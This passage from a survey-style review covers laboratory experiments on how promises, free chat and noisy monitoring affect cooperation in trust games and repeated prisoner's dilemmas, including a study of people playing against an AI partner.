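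Charness and Dufwenberg explain the agents' behaviour by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. Rolling costs an agent $4. Suppose he feels each dollar of an investor's disappointment as a loss of 60 cents. If he thinks she puts the chance of his rolling at 50 percent, he believes she expects $5 on average, so leaving her with nothing would feel like losing $3. That is less than the $4 he would give up by rolling, so he takes the $14. If he thinks a promise has raised her estimate to 80 percent, he believes she expects $8, and leaving her with nothing would feel like losing $4.80, so he rolls. The motive depends on what he thinks she expects, which researchers call a second-order belief.

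The experimenters paid agents for accurate guesses about investors' estimates. In all five conditions, agents who rolled guessed higher than agents who did not. In the $5 version with messages from agents, those who rolled guessed 73 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for those who did not.

Of the agents who made a promise, 79 percent rolled, compared with 33 percent of those who could have made one but did not. Some of this difference may arise because people who make promises are more likely to roll anyway. But the overall rate of rolling rose from 34 percent without messages to 57 percent when agents could send them, and it would have stayed the same if promises had only revealed who was already going to roll.

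Guilt aversion is still not the only explanation. An agent might roll because he dislikes breaking his word, and then assume that the investor expected him to roll. His decision to roll would then be the cause of his high guess about the investor's estimate. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this by comparing agents who could write messages with agents who could only receive them. Agents who made the same guess were about equally likely to roll in both groups. But that comparison assumes that the guesses cause the choice, which is the point in dispute.

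### Keeping one's own promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, varied whether a person had made the promise himself while keeping the other person's expectations nearly constant. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged short messages, and then a random draw made one of them the dictator, who faced the agent's choice from the earlier experiment, with euros instead of dollars. Half the dictators were then given a new recipient. Dictators knew about the switch and could read what the new recipient's first partner had written to her. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so a recipient who had received a promise from someone else expected as much as one who had received it from the dictator himself.

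The 192 participants played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. Dictators rolled in 69 percent of cases with their original partner and 54 percent with a new one. The table divides these cases by whether the dictator had promised to roll. Beliefs are the dictators' guesses about how strongly the recipient expected them to roll, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Recipient | Dictator had promised: belief | Dictator had promised: rolled | No promise: belief | No promise: rolled |
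|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original partner** | 0.80 | 73% | 0.60 | 52% |
| **New, with a promise from someone else** | 0.76 | 54% | 0.70 | 54% |
| **New, with no promise** | 0.62 | 52% | 0.58 | 56% |

Dictators who had made a promise were much more likely to roll for the person they had made it to than for someone who had received the same promise from another participant, though they thought both kinds of recipient had about the same expectations. New recipients who had received a promise expected more than those who had not, and dictators knew this but hardly treated them better. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping promises as such. Guilt about disappointing others may still play some part, because dictators who thought recipients expected more were more likely to roll, even after he allowed for promises and the switching of partners. But those dictators may have guessed high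 because they had decided to roll.

The results also count against the idea that a promise mainly reveals character. Dictators who had made a promise were no more generous to new recipients than dictators who had not. But 79 percent of participants' messages contained a promise, so making one could not have distinguished people very sharply.

Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) suggest a position between the two explanations in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*. They distinguish what others think a person will do from what they think he ought to do. In their version of the trust game, the investor learned what the agent had chosen, but the agent could pay to make a betrayal look like bad luck. An agent who cared only about his reputation could therefore betray the investor and pay to hide it. They found that a significant number of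 people complied because they thought the other person's claim on them was legitimate. This fits Vanberg's results, since a recipient has a claim against the person who made her a promise but not against a stranger.

Aumann's objection is weaker if people feel obliged to keep their promises. In the running example, a defector gains 25 points from a partner who believes her, so she will not lie if lying feels worse than losing 25 points. A partner who knows that some people feel this way has a reason to be more optimistic when he hears a promise. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* shows that even a very small cost can make messages partly informative, as long as it falls unequally on the two kinds of speaker. A sense of obligation can therefore explain why talk reduces doubt, as it seems to for the investors in Santa Barbara.

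### Where promises mislead or fail

People do not always feel obliged enough to make their messages reliable. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, the senders who broke their word had only ticked one of two options, and defecting on a cooperator raised their earnings from 90 to 120 pesetas. According to Cooper and Kühn, a 2010 study by Charness and Dufwenberg found that promises had less effect in a trust game when participants could send only a minimal promise instead of writing their own.

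Listeners may also believe more than they should. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) studied eight games, each played once, in which one player could announce a plan. Senders used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. Messages changed beliefs and behaviour even in games where players can work out a single solution by ruling out moves that are never the best choice. The single-round prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this type. Talk can therefore make a listener more confident without making her better informed, and a sender who understands this can exploit her.

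Feltovich studied a trust game in which messages from the person who decided how much money to return had little effect. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see that person's previous decision. A selfish partner can make the same promise as an honest one, but he can show the same record only if he has already given up money.

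## Experiments with communication before play

Communication increases cooperation in most experiments that allow it. Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise a cooperation rate of 40 percent to nearly 80 percent. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis estimated an increase of about 40 percentage points. In Balliet's data, face-to-face discussion increased cooperation more than written messages did, but there was no detectable difference between talking only before a repeated dilemma and talking throughout it.

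In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2025) compared many features of social dilemmas and found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what people do) raised cooperation the most. They found no association between cooperation and several other features, including whether players moved in turn, although moving in turn made a large difference in some of the repeated games in Valencia.

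These averages combine many kinds of dilemma, including single-round games in which a selfish player defects even if she is sure her partner will cooperate. They therefore cannot show whether talk works by reducing doubt about the partner. Experiments that measure what players expect, or vary what they stand to lose, provide better evidence.

### A model in which some doubt remains

The sucker's payoff, S, matters only to a player who has some doubt about her partner. Changing S would therefore still matter to people who had talked if talk only reduced their doubt, but not if talk removed it. Andres built a model and an experiment around this distinction.

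The model uses the familiar choice between grim trigger and always defect. Without talk, a player thinks her partner equally likely to follow either strategy. With talk, she puts the probability p of grim trigger somewhere between one half and 1, but never at 1. Rearranging the formula for the threshold belief gives the lowest continuation probability at which grim trigger is worthwhile for a player with belief p:

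δ = (p(g − l) + l) / (p(1 + g − l) + l)

When p is 1, the loss l drops out and the formula becomes g/(1 + g), the condition for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. When p is one half, the formula becomes the condition for risk dominance.

In the experiment, T was 100, R was 90, P was 80 and δ was 0.75. S was 70 for some participants and 0 for others. If the partner plays grim trigger, a player can expect 360 points from grim trigger and 340 from always defect, a gain of 20. If the partner always defects, grim trigger costs her 10 points when S is 70 and 80 points when S is 0. The threshold belief p* is therefore 10/30, or 0.33, in the first game and 80/100, or 0.80, in the second. The table shows how the lowest workable δ changes with her belief:

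| Belief that the partner plays grim trigger | S = 70 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| **0.75** | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| **0.9** | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As she becomes more confident, the two columns converge, so the model predicts that talk will increase cooperation and weaken, but not eliminate, the effect of S.

### Sixty seconds of chat

Andres tested these predictions with 132 students at the University of Potsdam. Each played five repeated games, always with a new partner and with the same value of S. In half of the conditions, the two partners could write to each other freely for 60 seconds before the first round. In the first and last games, students also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate in the first round. The figures are percentages:

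| | Average estimate, first game | Average estimate, last game | Cooperated in first round, first game | Cooperated in first round, last game | Cooperated in first round, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 70, no chat** | 55 | 41 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| **S = 70, chat** | 82 | 82 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| **S = 0, no chat** | 35 | 16 | 36 | 19 | 22 |
| **S = 0, chat** | 85 | 68 | 87 | 70 | 78 |

Chat greatly increased both cooperation and the expectation of it. With S at 0, the results fit the threshold belief well. Students who could not chat had expectations far below the required 80 percent, and few cooperated. Those who could chat put the probability of cooperation at 85 percent in the first game, and most cooperated.

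The fit is worse with S at 70. Students who could not chat began with an average estimate of 55 percent, well above the required 33 percent, yet almost half defected. Only 2 of the 15 more pessimistic students cooperated, compared with 14 of the other 15. The median estimate was 65 percent, so some of the pessimists may have been confident enough to cooperate by the standard of p*. If people want more confidence than p* requires, the rise in the average estimate from 55 to 82 percent can explain why chat helped so much. But chat also let students make promises, and a wish to keep a promise would have increased cooperation even among those who were already confident enough.

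S still mattered after talk. The two chat conditions started with similar cooperation, at 90 and 87 percent, but by the last game everyone cooperated when S was 70, compared with 70 percent when it was 0. Andres attributes this to remaining doubt. The students' estimates support that interpretation to some extent, since they put the probability at only 82 percent in a game where every partner cooperated. (People may also avoid the ends of a scale when nobody pays them to be accurate.)

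The lower payoff may also have made students expect less cooperation, since their partners had more to lose too. In the last game with chat, students expected 82 percent cooperation when S was 70 and 68 percent when it was 0, and the 68 percent estimate was almost exactly right. The model holds belief fixed while S changes, so in the model the whole difference comes from the larger loss.

All these results come from a small sample, because students changed partners only within groups of six, so each chat condition provides five independent groups. With S at 0, these groups differed a lot from one another. The effect of chat is much clearer than the effect of S after chat. In one-sided tests, the effect of S after chat was significant in the last game (p = 0.035) but not in the first or fourth, and it just missed the 5 percent level over all five games (p = 0.055).

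The estimates also have weaknesses. Students gave them after choosing a move, and estimated only the partner's first move, not his whole strategy. Andres did not pay for accuracy, out of concern that payment would affect how students played later.

Andres ended the 2023 paper by suggesting that a belief of about three quarters could serve as a standard assumption for games with talk, as one half does for games without it. This does not fit the experiment. Cooperation at S = 0 requires a belief of 0.80, so a player with the suggested belief should defect, yet 78 percent cooperated. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, used 0.9 for the same data, which makes cooperation worthwhile at both values of S. This is close to the median estimates after chat, which ranged from 85 to 91 percent. But the 0.9 comes from the data it explains, so only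 experiments with other payoffs can show whether it is useful for prediction.

The later paper also estimated which strategies the students followed. With S at 70, chat reduced the share who always defected from 37 percent to zero. With S at 0, it reduced that share from 79 to 13 percent and raised the share who followed grim trigger from 7 to 54 percent. Most of the change was therefore from unconditional defection to conditional cooperation, as the two-strategy model assumes.

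Andres used an algorithm to group the 150 chats by the similarity of their words. Apart from a few that contained only greetings, the chats fell into two groups. In one, the partners agreed to choose the cooperative move, with words such as "perfect" and "super". In the other, they discussed both moves and often used the words "risk" and "trust". Two student assistants sorted the chats by hand and arrived at a similar division. In later games, pairs who had discussed both moves expected less cooperation and cooperated less. Their discussion may have raised doubts, or people who already had doubts may have brought up defection.

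### Before and after a conversation

Bruttel and Petrishcheva avoided two of these weaknesses by asking participants for their expectations before they chose and paying them for accurate ones. They had 144 participants in Potsdam play a single-round prisoner's dilemma twice, with T = 80, R = 50, P = 20 and S = 10. Participants could not communicate in the first game, but before the second each chatted freely for five minutes with a new partner. Nobody learned the result of the first game until the end.

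Participants said which move they thought their partner was more likely to choose, and then how certain they were, on a scale from "blind guess" to "absolutely sure". They answered both questions in the first game, again just before the chat, and again just after it.

| | First game, no chat | Second game, before chat | Second game, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected the partner to cooperate (percent)** | 56 | 76 | 86 |
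| **Average certainty (0 to 100)** | 70 | 77 | 89 |
| **Cooperated (percent)** | 44 | | 64 |

Optimism that the partner would cooperate rose by 20 points, which matched the rise in actual cooperation. Two thirds of the increase came before the chat began, so participants seem to have known that people cooperate more after talking. During the chat, 21 people changed from expecting defection to expecting cooperation, and 7 changed the other way. Pessimists tended to become optimistic when their partner wrote that both should cooperate and confirmed it with a "yes". Optimists tended to lose confidence when the partner also wrote about defecting.

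Participants later estimated the chance that their partner had cooperated at 79 percent on average, 15 points above the actual rate. This overconfidence agrees with other evidence that people believe more of what they hear than they should.

In this game, a player earns 10 points less by cooperating than by defecting if her partner defects, and 30 points less if he cooperates, so reassurance that he will cooperate gives a selfish player no reason to do the same. The increase of 20 percentage points must therefore come from people who want to match a cooperative partner, keep a promise or help someone they have just talked to.

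The effects of participants' certainty about their partner's move fit this explanation. Without chat, greater certainty reduced cooperation among those who expected defection but made no difference among those who expected cooperation. After chat, those who expected cooperation cooperated more if they were more certain. Bruttel and Petrishcheva suggest that people care enough about a partner's earnings to respond in this way only after talking. Too few people still expected defection after the chat to show how certainty affected them.

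The study was designed mainly to test whether talk makes beliefs more precise as well as more optimistic. Average certainty rose by 12 points during the chat. But someone who thinks cooperation is 95 percent likely will feel surer of her prediction than someone who puts it at 60 percent, even if both are equally confident in their percentages. The higher certainty scores may therefore reflect only greater optimism.

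Bruttel and Petrishcheva tried to separate greater optimism from greater precision by converting each pair of answers into a single percentage. For example, a person who expected cooperation and rated her certainty at 80 received a score of 90 percent. The average score was 83 percent, compared with 79 percent when they asked for the probability directly, and they treat the 4-point difference as a minimum estimate of the gain in precision. However, participants answered the direct question only after making their choice, and that question was worded differently. Either could produce a 4-point gap, so the evidence for greater optimism is much stronger than the evidence for greater precision.

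### Where confidence can help and where it cannot

If talking before play works by increasing players' confidence in each other, it should help most in games where cooperation fails because players lack that confidence, and help little in games where cooperating is unprofitable however confident they are. Boczoń and colleagues tested both cases with the four-player game in which a failed attempt to cooperate cost $9 and cooperation had almost disappeared.

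Participants in these sessions played ten repeated games without communication. Before each of the next ten, the four members of a group could chat freely. The continuation probability was 3/4 in some sessions and 1/2 in others. The table gives percentages for the last five games, from a 2021 version of the study, and compares them with the original sessions, which never had chat:

| | No chat, δ = 3/4 | Chat, δ = 3/4 | Chat, δ = 1/2 |
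|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated in the first round** | 3.5 | 98.8 | 30.0 |
| **Cooperated in later rounds** | 0.6 | 80.6 | 4.4 |
| **Saw all three others cooperate in later rounds** | 0 | 75.6 | 0.2 |

At δ = 3/4, participants played ten games without communication, then had a short conversation before further play. The conversation raised cooperation at the start of the game from almost none to almost universal. The payoffs did not change, so few of the earlier defectors can have simply preferred to exploit others.

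Chat may have helped by giving each player reason to trust the other three more. It may also have lowered the confidence she needed in each of them from 0.69 to 0.33, because once all four had accepted the same proposal, she may have expected the others either all to keep to it or all to abandon it.

At δ = 1/2, cooperation is only just an equilibrium. A player who is certain that the other three will play grim trigger earns the same on average whether she cooperates or defects, and if she has any doubt, she does better by defecting. Chat did not sustain cooperation in this game. Players saw all three others cooperate in 9.4 percent of first rounds, more than three times the 2.7 percent (0.3³) expected if cooperators had been spread randomly among the groups. Some groups had evidently made agreements, but these broke down almost immediately.

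This result is hard to reconcile with a strong sense of obligation, which should have led people to keep their word at δ = 1/2 too. In the Potsdam single-round game, where cooperating never pays a selfish player, 64 percent cooperated after a chat. In the four-player game, by contrast, a single defector ruins the outcome for everyone else. The players also had more experience, since the four-player figures come from the sixteenth to twentieth repeated games, while the Potsdam participants made one decision after talking and had never seen anyone break an agreement. People may take promises less seriously once they have seen others break them.

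The comparison between the two continuation probabilities is somewhat imprecise because reducing δ from 3/4 to 1/2 raises the required confidence to certainty but also makes cooperation less valuable in general. Adding a version with δ = 0.6 would help. Cooperation would then be worthwhile if a player thought it at least two thirds likely that all three others would cooperate, so reassurance could still make a difference.

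Boczoń and colleagues conclude that the threshold should not be used to predict behaviour when people can make explicit agreements, whereas Andres would keep it and assume that players have a stronger belief that their partner will cooperate. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the payoffs still determine how confident a player must be in her partner to cooperate, but they are a very poor guide to how confident she is after a conversation.

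### Free conversation and fixed messages

All the experiments above let people write whatever they liked. According to surveys that Boczoń and colleagues cite, limited and structured messages usually bring small, temporary gains in cooperation, while free conversation brings large and lasting ones.

In Cooper and Kühn's pricing game, threats to punish undercutting were the most effective messages. Players made credible threats when they could write freely but not when they had to use a limited set of messages, even though the set allowed threats. Apparently, having a suitable message available is not enough if players do not see why they should send it.

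*Playing Against the Machine* cites an experiment by Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2018) in which pre-programmed messages from a computer partner roughly doubled mutual cooperation. By contrast, Gabriele Camera and colleagues (2013) found that structured promises did not help strangers cooperate when they could observe only the group's overall behaviour.

How much people need to say probably depends on the game. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with equal payoffs, "let's both choose A" identifies the outcome that both want, and each can work out that the other may retaliate against a defection. In Cooper and Kühn's game, agreeing to cooperate in the first period did not settle which of the three later prices the players would choose if one player cheated.

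### Talking to an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Chowdhury Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos studied chat with a partner whose behaviour hardly varied. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated games. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and δ was 0.8, so the threshold belief was 0.27. Most participants played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. The model had no memory of earlier repeated games when it started a new one.

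Some of these participants could not chat with the AI, some chatted only before the first round of each game, and some chatted before every round. A fourth set chatted before every round with another participant. The table shows how often participants themselves cooperated, in percent:

| | First rounds | All rounds | All rounds, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI partner, no chat** | 58 | 49 | 55 |
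| **AI partner, chat before the game** | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| **AI partner, chat before every round** | 89 | 85 | 83 |
| **Human partner, chat before every round** | 83 | 76 | 80 |

One conversation before the game increased cooperation by 35 percentage points. Chatting before every round increased it by less than one point more than a single conversation did (p = 0.89).

In games without chat, doubt about the AI's first move does not explain well why so many people defected. The AI opened with cooperation in at least 98 percent of those games, and participants could see this after every first round. When cooperation broke down, the participant had almost always defected first. Yet an estimated 40 percent of participants followed a strategy of always defecting. This was a mistake because the AI mostly played tit-for-tat, so a participant could expect 150 points from cooperating throughout and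 only 105 from always defecting.

Participants may have thought that a machine would put up with exploitation, or they may not have realised how much its retaliation would reduce their payoffs. Chat could have corrected either mistake. In nearly every conversation before a game, the AI's messages included a rule for responding to the participant's moves, such as copying them or never cooperating again after a defection. Only 21 percent of participants' contributions contained any rule. If chat worked because the AI stated its rule, it reduced doubt about how the partner would respond to defection more than doubt about whether the partner would cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

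Participants were not randomly assigned to chat or no chat, which weakens the comparison further. Both groups who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, but Anwar and Georgalos had exhausted the pool of participants there, so they ran the no-chat condition and the human pairs in Birmingham. The instructions and software were identical, and a difference between two groups of British undergraduates is unlikely to account for 35 points, but it could account for a few.

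That matters more for the comparison between human and AI partners, where the differences are small. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person (p = 0.051), and the difference shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The most common best-fitting strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each at 40 percent. But these strategies produce different moves only after someone has defected, and only about 16 percent of rounds with the AI came after a defection. Many of the apparent unconditional cooperators may have been willing to retaliate but never had a reason to.

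People wrote differently to each other than to the AI. Half of their contributions to a chat with a human partner before a round were no longer than two words, and almost none mentioned punishment or conditions. Still, 45 percent contained a commitment to a move, and cooperation was high. In conversations with the AI, one side or the other often threatened to punish defection. When they chatted before every round, the side that made the threat carried it out only half the time, whereas conditional offers to cooperate were honoured in 98 percent of cases in which the partner cooperated. These figures combine the AI's messages with the participants', so they do not show how reliable people were on their own.

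Anwar and Georgalos think that further chat added nothing because the AI almost always cooperated at the start and rarely defected first, so the partners had little to repair. Chat during the game may help more between people, who defect more often and sometimes want to make up afterwards. In an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler with the same payoffs and continuation probability, chatting before every round increased cooperation between people by 11 points more than a single chat did. However, those players also sometimes saw each other's moves incorrectly.

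## Communication when actions are observed with error

Two people who have agreed to cooperate can normally see in every round whether the other is keeping to the agreement. Under imperfect monitoring, they can't be sure. A poor result at work may reflect bad luck or low effort, and a friend who cancels dinner may be ill or have had a better offer. Each bad outcome raises a new doubt about what the partner has just done, even if the two trusted each other at the start.

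Suppose an error turns one move in ten into its opposite. A player who was 98 percent sure that her partner would choose to cooperate sees him defect. The chance that this was an accident is 0.098/(0.098 + 0.018), or 84 percent. If she had been only 50 percent sure of him, it would be 10 percent. Initial confidence therefore helps protect a pair against their first accident, but a second defection in a row greatly weakens that protection. If she thinks he meant either to cooperate both times or to defect both times, the chance that he meant to cooperate falls to 38 percent.

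### How one mistake spreads

Strategies that work well with accurate information can turn one accident into a long conflict. Suppose two tit-for-tat players face the payoffs of the running example (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12), and the first player defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
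| **Second player** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Points** | 40, 40 | 50, 12 | 12, 50 | 50, 12 | 12, 50 | 50, 12 |

After one mistake, two players who copy each other's last move take turns retaliating and average 31 points a round instead of 40. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Two grim-trigger players would do worse, because they never cooperate again after a mistake. If each move goes wrong one time in eight, they have only a 45 percent chance of getting through three rounds without a mistake.

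Forgiveness ends the cycle and restores mutual cooperation. If the second player cooperates in round 3 instead of retaliating, she gives up 10 points in that round but earns 40 instead of 12 in the next. However, a partner who knows that she overlooks single defections can exploit her. Under tit-for-two-tats, for example, a player defects only after her partner defects twice in a row. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating therefore averages 45 points a round, while the forgiving player averages 26.

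### How people respond to noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people handle this trade-off without talking. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated games in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. In the main sessions, one move in eight came out as its opposite. Players learned when this had happened to their own move, but not to their partner's.

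When the benefit was 3 points, too small for cooperation to be an equilibrium, players cooperated 32 percent of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated between 49 and 61 percent of the time. At the highest benefit, an error rate of 1/16 did not visibly reduce cooperation, which was 82 percent compared with 78 percent without errors, but an error rate of 1/8 reduced it to 59 percent.

Players were also more patient when actions were observed with error. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency. Forgiveness, their term for returning to cooperation after punishing, rose less, from 6–28 percent to 18–33 percent. Few people played tit-for-tat. The common cooperative strategies punished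 only after two or three defections, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in these games.

Some players reported trying to exploit this patience by defecting at the start and cooperating later, or by cooperating once and then defecting in the hope that their partner would think the defection was an error.

The threshold belief predicted cooperation less well than it does in games without noise. Tit-for-Tat is risk dominant over Always Defect only when the benefit is at least 5 points, yet cooperation rose most between benefits of 3 and 4 points.

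### Saying what one meant to do

If errors hide intentions, players could simply announce them. Arechar, Dreber, Fudenberg and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested this with the same continuation probability and an error rate of 1/8. In every round, a player chose a move and also sent one of two messages, stating that she had chosen to cooperate or to defect. Errors could change the move but not the message. An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), gives these percentages of cooperation for 312 participants in Nottingham:

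| Benefit to the partner | First round, no messages | First round, messages | All rounds, no messages | All rounds, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 points** | 47 | 60 | 33 | 44 |
| **3 points** | 39 | 28 | 25 | 21 |

Messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high. The 2017 paper reports that they reduced overall cooperation when returns were low. In the 2016 version, however, that overall decrease was not significant (p = 0.31) and the first-round decrease was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), so the evidence that messages can reduce cooperation is weaker than the evidence that they can increase it.

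Most messages were honest, matching the player's intended move 78 percent of the time in the high-return game and 68 percent in the low-return game. But 92 percent of players in the high-return game and 98 percent in the low-return game lied at least once, almost always by defecting and claiming to have cooperated. These lies undermined honest players' explanations for accidental defections. When a player saw a defection along with a claim that the partner had meant to cooperate, the claim was true only 24 percent of the time in the high-return game and 8 percent in the low-return game. Such claims were still some evidence of an accident, since the reported shares of honest and dishonest messages imply that only about 10 and 3 percent of all the defections players saw were accidental.

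Listeners trusted the excuse about as much as this suggests they should, but only briefly. In the high-return game, 52 percent cooperated after hearing it if their partner had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 32 percent if the partner admitted to defecting on purpose. When a partner made the excuse twice in a row, only 16 percent cooperated. In the low-return game, the three figures were 31, 14 and 7 percent.

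Arechar and colleagues suggest that communication helped when the returns to cooperation were high because many people wanted to cooperate but doubted their partners. Simple strategies such as grim trigger can sustain cooperation in that game, although always defect is risk dominant. At low returns, those strategies fail unless players can see each other's intentions. Messages might have revealed those intentions if people had been honest enough, but the players in Nottingham had no reason to believe each other. When David Rand and colleagues showed players each other's true intentions in a 2015 experiment, cooperation did increase at low returns.

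The effect of returns may depend on what people can talk about. *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring* describes an experiment in which players reported what they had seen of their partner's move instead of their own intended move. Most reports were truthful. In this experiment, talk increased cooperation when returns were low and had no significant effect when they were high.

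### One conversation or many

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) compared a single free chat between partners with repeated ones. Each of the 458 participants in Konstanz played seven repeated games, each with a new partner and a continuation probability of 0.8. Players received a signal of their partner's move that was wrong 10 percent of the time. A player's payoff depended on her own move and the signal she received. After a signal of cooperation, she earned 30 if she had cooperated and 37 if she had defected. After a signal of defection, she earned nothing if she had cooperated and 17 if she had defected.

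The experimenters varied what players could see. Under perfect monitoring, both players saw the actual moves as well as the signals, so an error could reduce a player's points but not make her partner look like a cheat. Under public monitoring, they saw both signals but not each other's moves. Under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the partner. If a player cooperates but her partner receives a bad signal about her, he may then retaliate, and she cannot know that he had a reason to.

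Some pairs could not chat, some chatted for two minutes before the first round, and others also chatted for 40 seconds before every later round. The table, based on the 2018 version by Dvorak and Fehrler, shows the percentage who cooperated in the first round of the last three games, and how many percentage points cooperation fell between rounds 1 and 11 across all games:

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
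|---|---|---|---|
| **First round, no chat** | 38 | 28 | 43 |
| **First round, chat before the game** | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| **First round, chat before every round** | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| **Fall by round 11, chat before the game** | 10 | 31 | 35 |
| **Fall by round 11, chat before every round** | 0 | 8 | under 1 |

One conversation was enough to start cooperation in all three conditions, even though noise raises the threshold belief from 0.40 under perfect monitoring to 0.76 under public and 0.77 under private monitoring. But one conversation sustained cooperation only when players could see each other's actual moves. When they could neither see those moves nor keep talking, about a third of participants had stopped cooperating by round 11.

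The pattern is clearer in how long cooperation lasted than in its average level. Across all seven games, chatting before every round raised average cooperation in every condition, and the gain was not significantly larger under noise. Participants needed some experience before a single chat worked fully under perfect monitoring. By the last game, a single chat did as well as repeated chat under perfect monitoring but still did significantly worse under noise.

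Dvorak and Fehrler found no sign that repeated chat did harm by weakening the threat of punishment. It could have done so because a pair who can talk after a defection may agree to forget it, and if both expect this from the start, the threat no longer deters anyone. Chat did make players more lenient. Under public monitoring, those who had cooperated and then received a bad signal cooperated again 43 percent of the time without chat, 68 percent after one chat and 79 percent with repeated chat. Repeated chat also helped pairs recover. After defecting and receiving a bad signal, 34 percent of players returned to cooperation if they could keep chatting, compared with 14 percent if they had chatted once.

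### What people said after a bad signal

Before the first round, almost every pair discussed mutual cooperation, but very few discussed what to do if something went wrong. This hardly mattered under perfect monitoring, because players who kept to the agreement could see that their partners were doing the same. Under noise, two players who always cooperate have a 19 percent chance of at least one bad signal in any round, and a 65 percent chance within five rounds. Most pairs were therefore likely to face a situation their agreement did not cover.

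After their first bad signal, pairs who could keep talking used the next chat mainly to exchange information, according to the message counts in Dvorak and Fehrler's 2024 appendix. Messages about moves, signals or payoffs rose from 34 percent when all had gone well to 66 percent under public monitoring and 64 percent under private monitoring. Many people wrote that they had earned 0, which told the partner both that they had cooperated and that they had received a bad signal. Nearly a fifth expressed disappointment. Accusations of cheating were more common under private monitoring (14 percent) than under public monitoring (5 percent). Proposals to cooperate were hardly more common than when all had gone well (16 percent compared with 15 under public monitoring), and the coders found no threats of punishment.

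Excuses were far more reliable than in Nottingham. When a bad signal made a player look like a defector and she claimed to have cooperated, she was telling the truth 83 percent of the time under public monitoring and 61 percent under private monitoring. People may be more reluctant to lie when they chat freely than when they tick one of two options. But even equally dishonest players would have given more reliable excuses, because when nearly everyone cooperates, most bad signals are accidents. The agreement at the start therefore made later explanations easier to believe.

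Under private monitoring, pairs were more likely to cooperate after a bad signal if the player who received it mentioned it, or if the other player said she had cooperated. Once one player had sent such a message, a message from the other added little. These correlations may not be causal, since people who intend to keep cooperating may also be more willing to explain themselves. Sharing information also cannot fully explain the cooperation, because players reported only a third of their bad signals, yet cooperation barely declined. Under public monitoring, small talk and off-topic chat predicted later cooperation more clearly than claims of innocence did. Regular friendly contact may itself reassure people that a partner still means well.

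Cartels seem to use talk in similar ways. Dvorak and Fehrler cite Genesove and Mullin's study of a sugar-refining cartel whose members met weekly, partly to adapt their agreement and partly to work out whether anyone had cheated.

### Detecting betrayal without talk

Better evidence about a partner's moves could replace some of this communication. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested a way to identify defection from the signals. All pairs chatted once before each game, and both players saw both signals, each of which was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one condition, the errors in the two signals were independent. In the other, players who made the same move always received identical signals, either both right or both wrong. Two rival firms are in a similar position if their sales rise and fall together whenever they charge the same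 price.

With correlated signals, two cooperators always see matching signals. If one of them defects, the signals differ 68 percent of the time, and when they do, the cooperator knows for certain that the other defected. Players can therefore sustain full cooperation in equilibrium by cooperating until the signals differ and defecting from then on. With separate errors, cooperation narrowly fails to be an equilibrium at these payoffs.

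More than half of the participants with correlated signals used strategies based on mismatches, but they cooperated no more than the others (78 percent compared with 79). In the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with correlated signals and by 9 points with separate errors. This was because a player who had cooperated and saw a bad signal only about her partner cooperated again 79 percent of the time if the signal could have been an error, but 33 percent of the time if it proved that he had defected.

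Uncertainty helped sustain cooperation here, because people who could not be sure that their partner had defected gave them the benefit of the doubt. Certainty would have helped if it had deterred defection, but enough people defected anyway that punishment was frequent. Players may also not have fully understood the signals. A mismatch also proves that the partner defected when the cooperator's own signal is the bad one, yet 83 percent of cooperators in that position kept cooperating, although this estimate is imprecise. Almost nobody mentioned matching signals in the chat, so few pairs can have warned each other that a mismatch would end their cooperation.

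### Which doubts return

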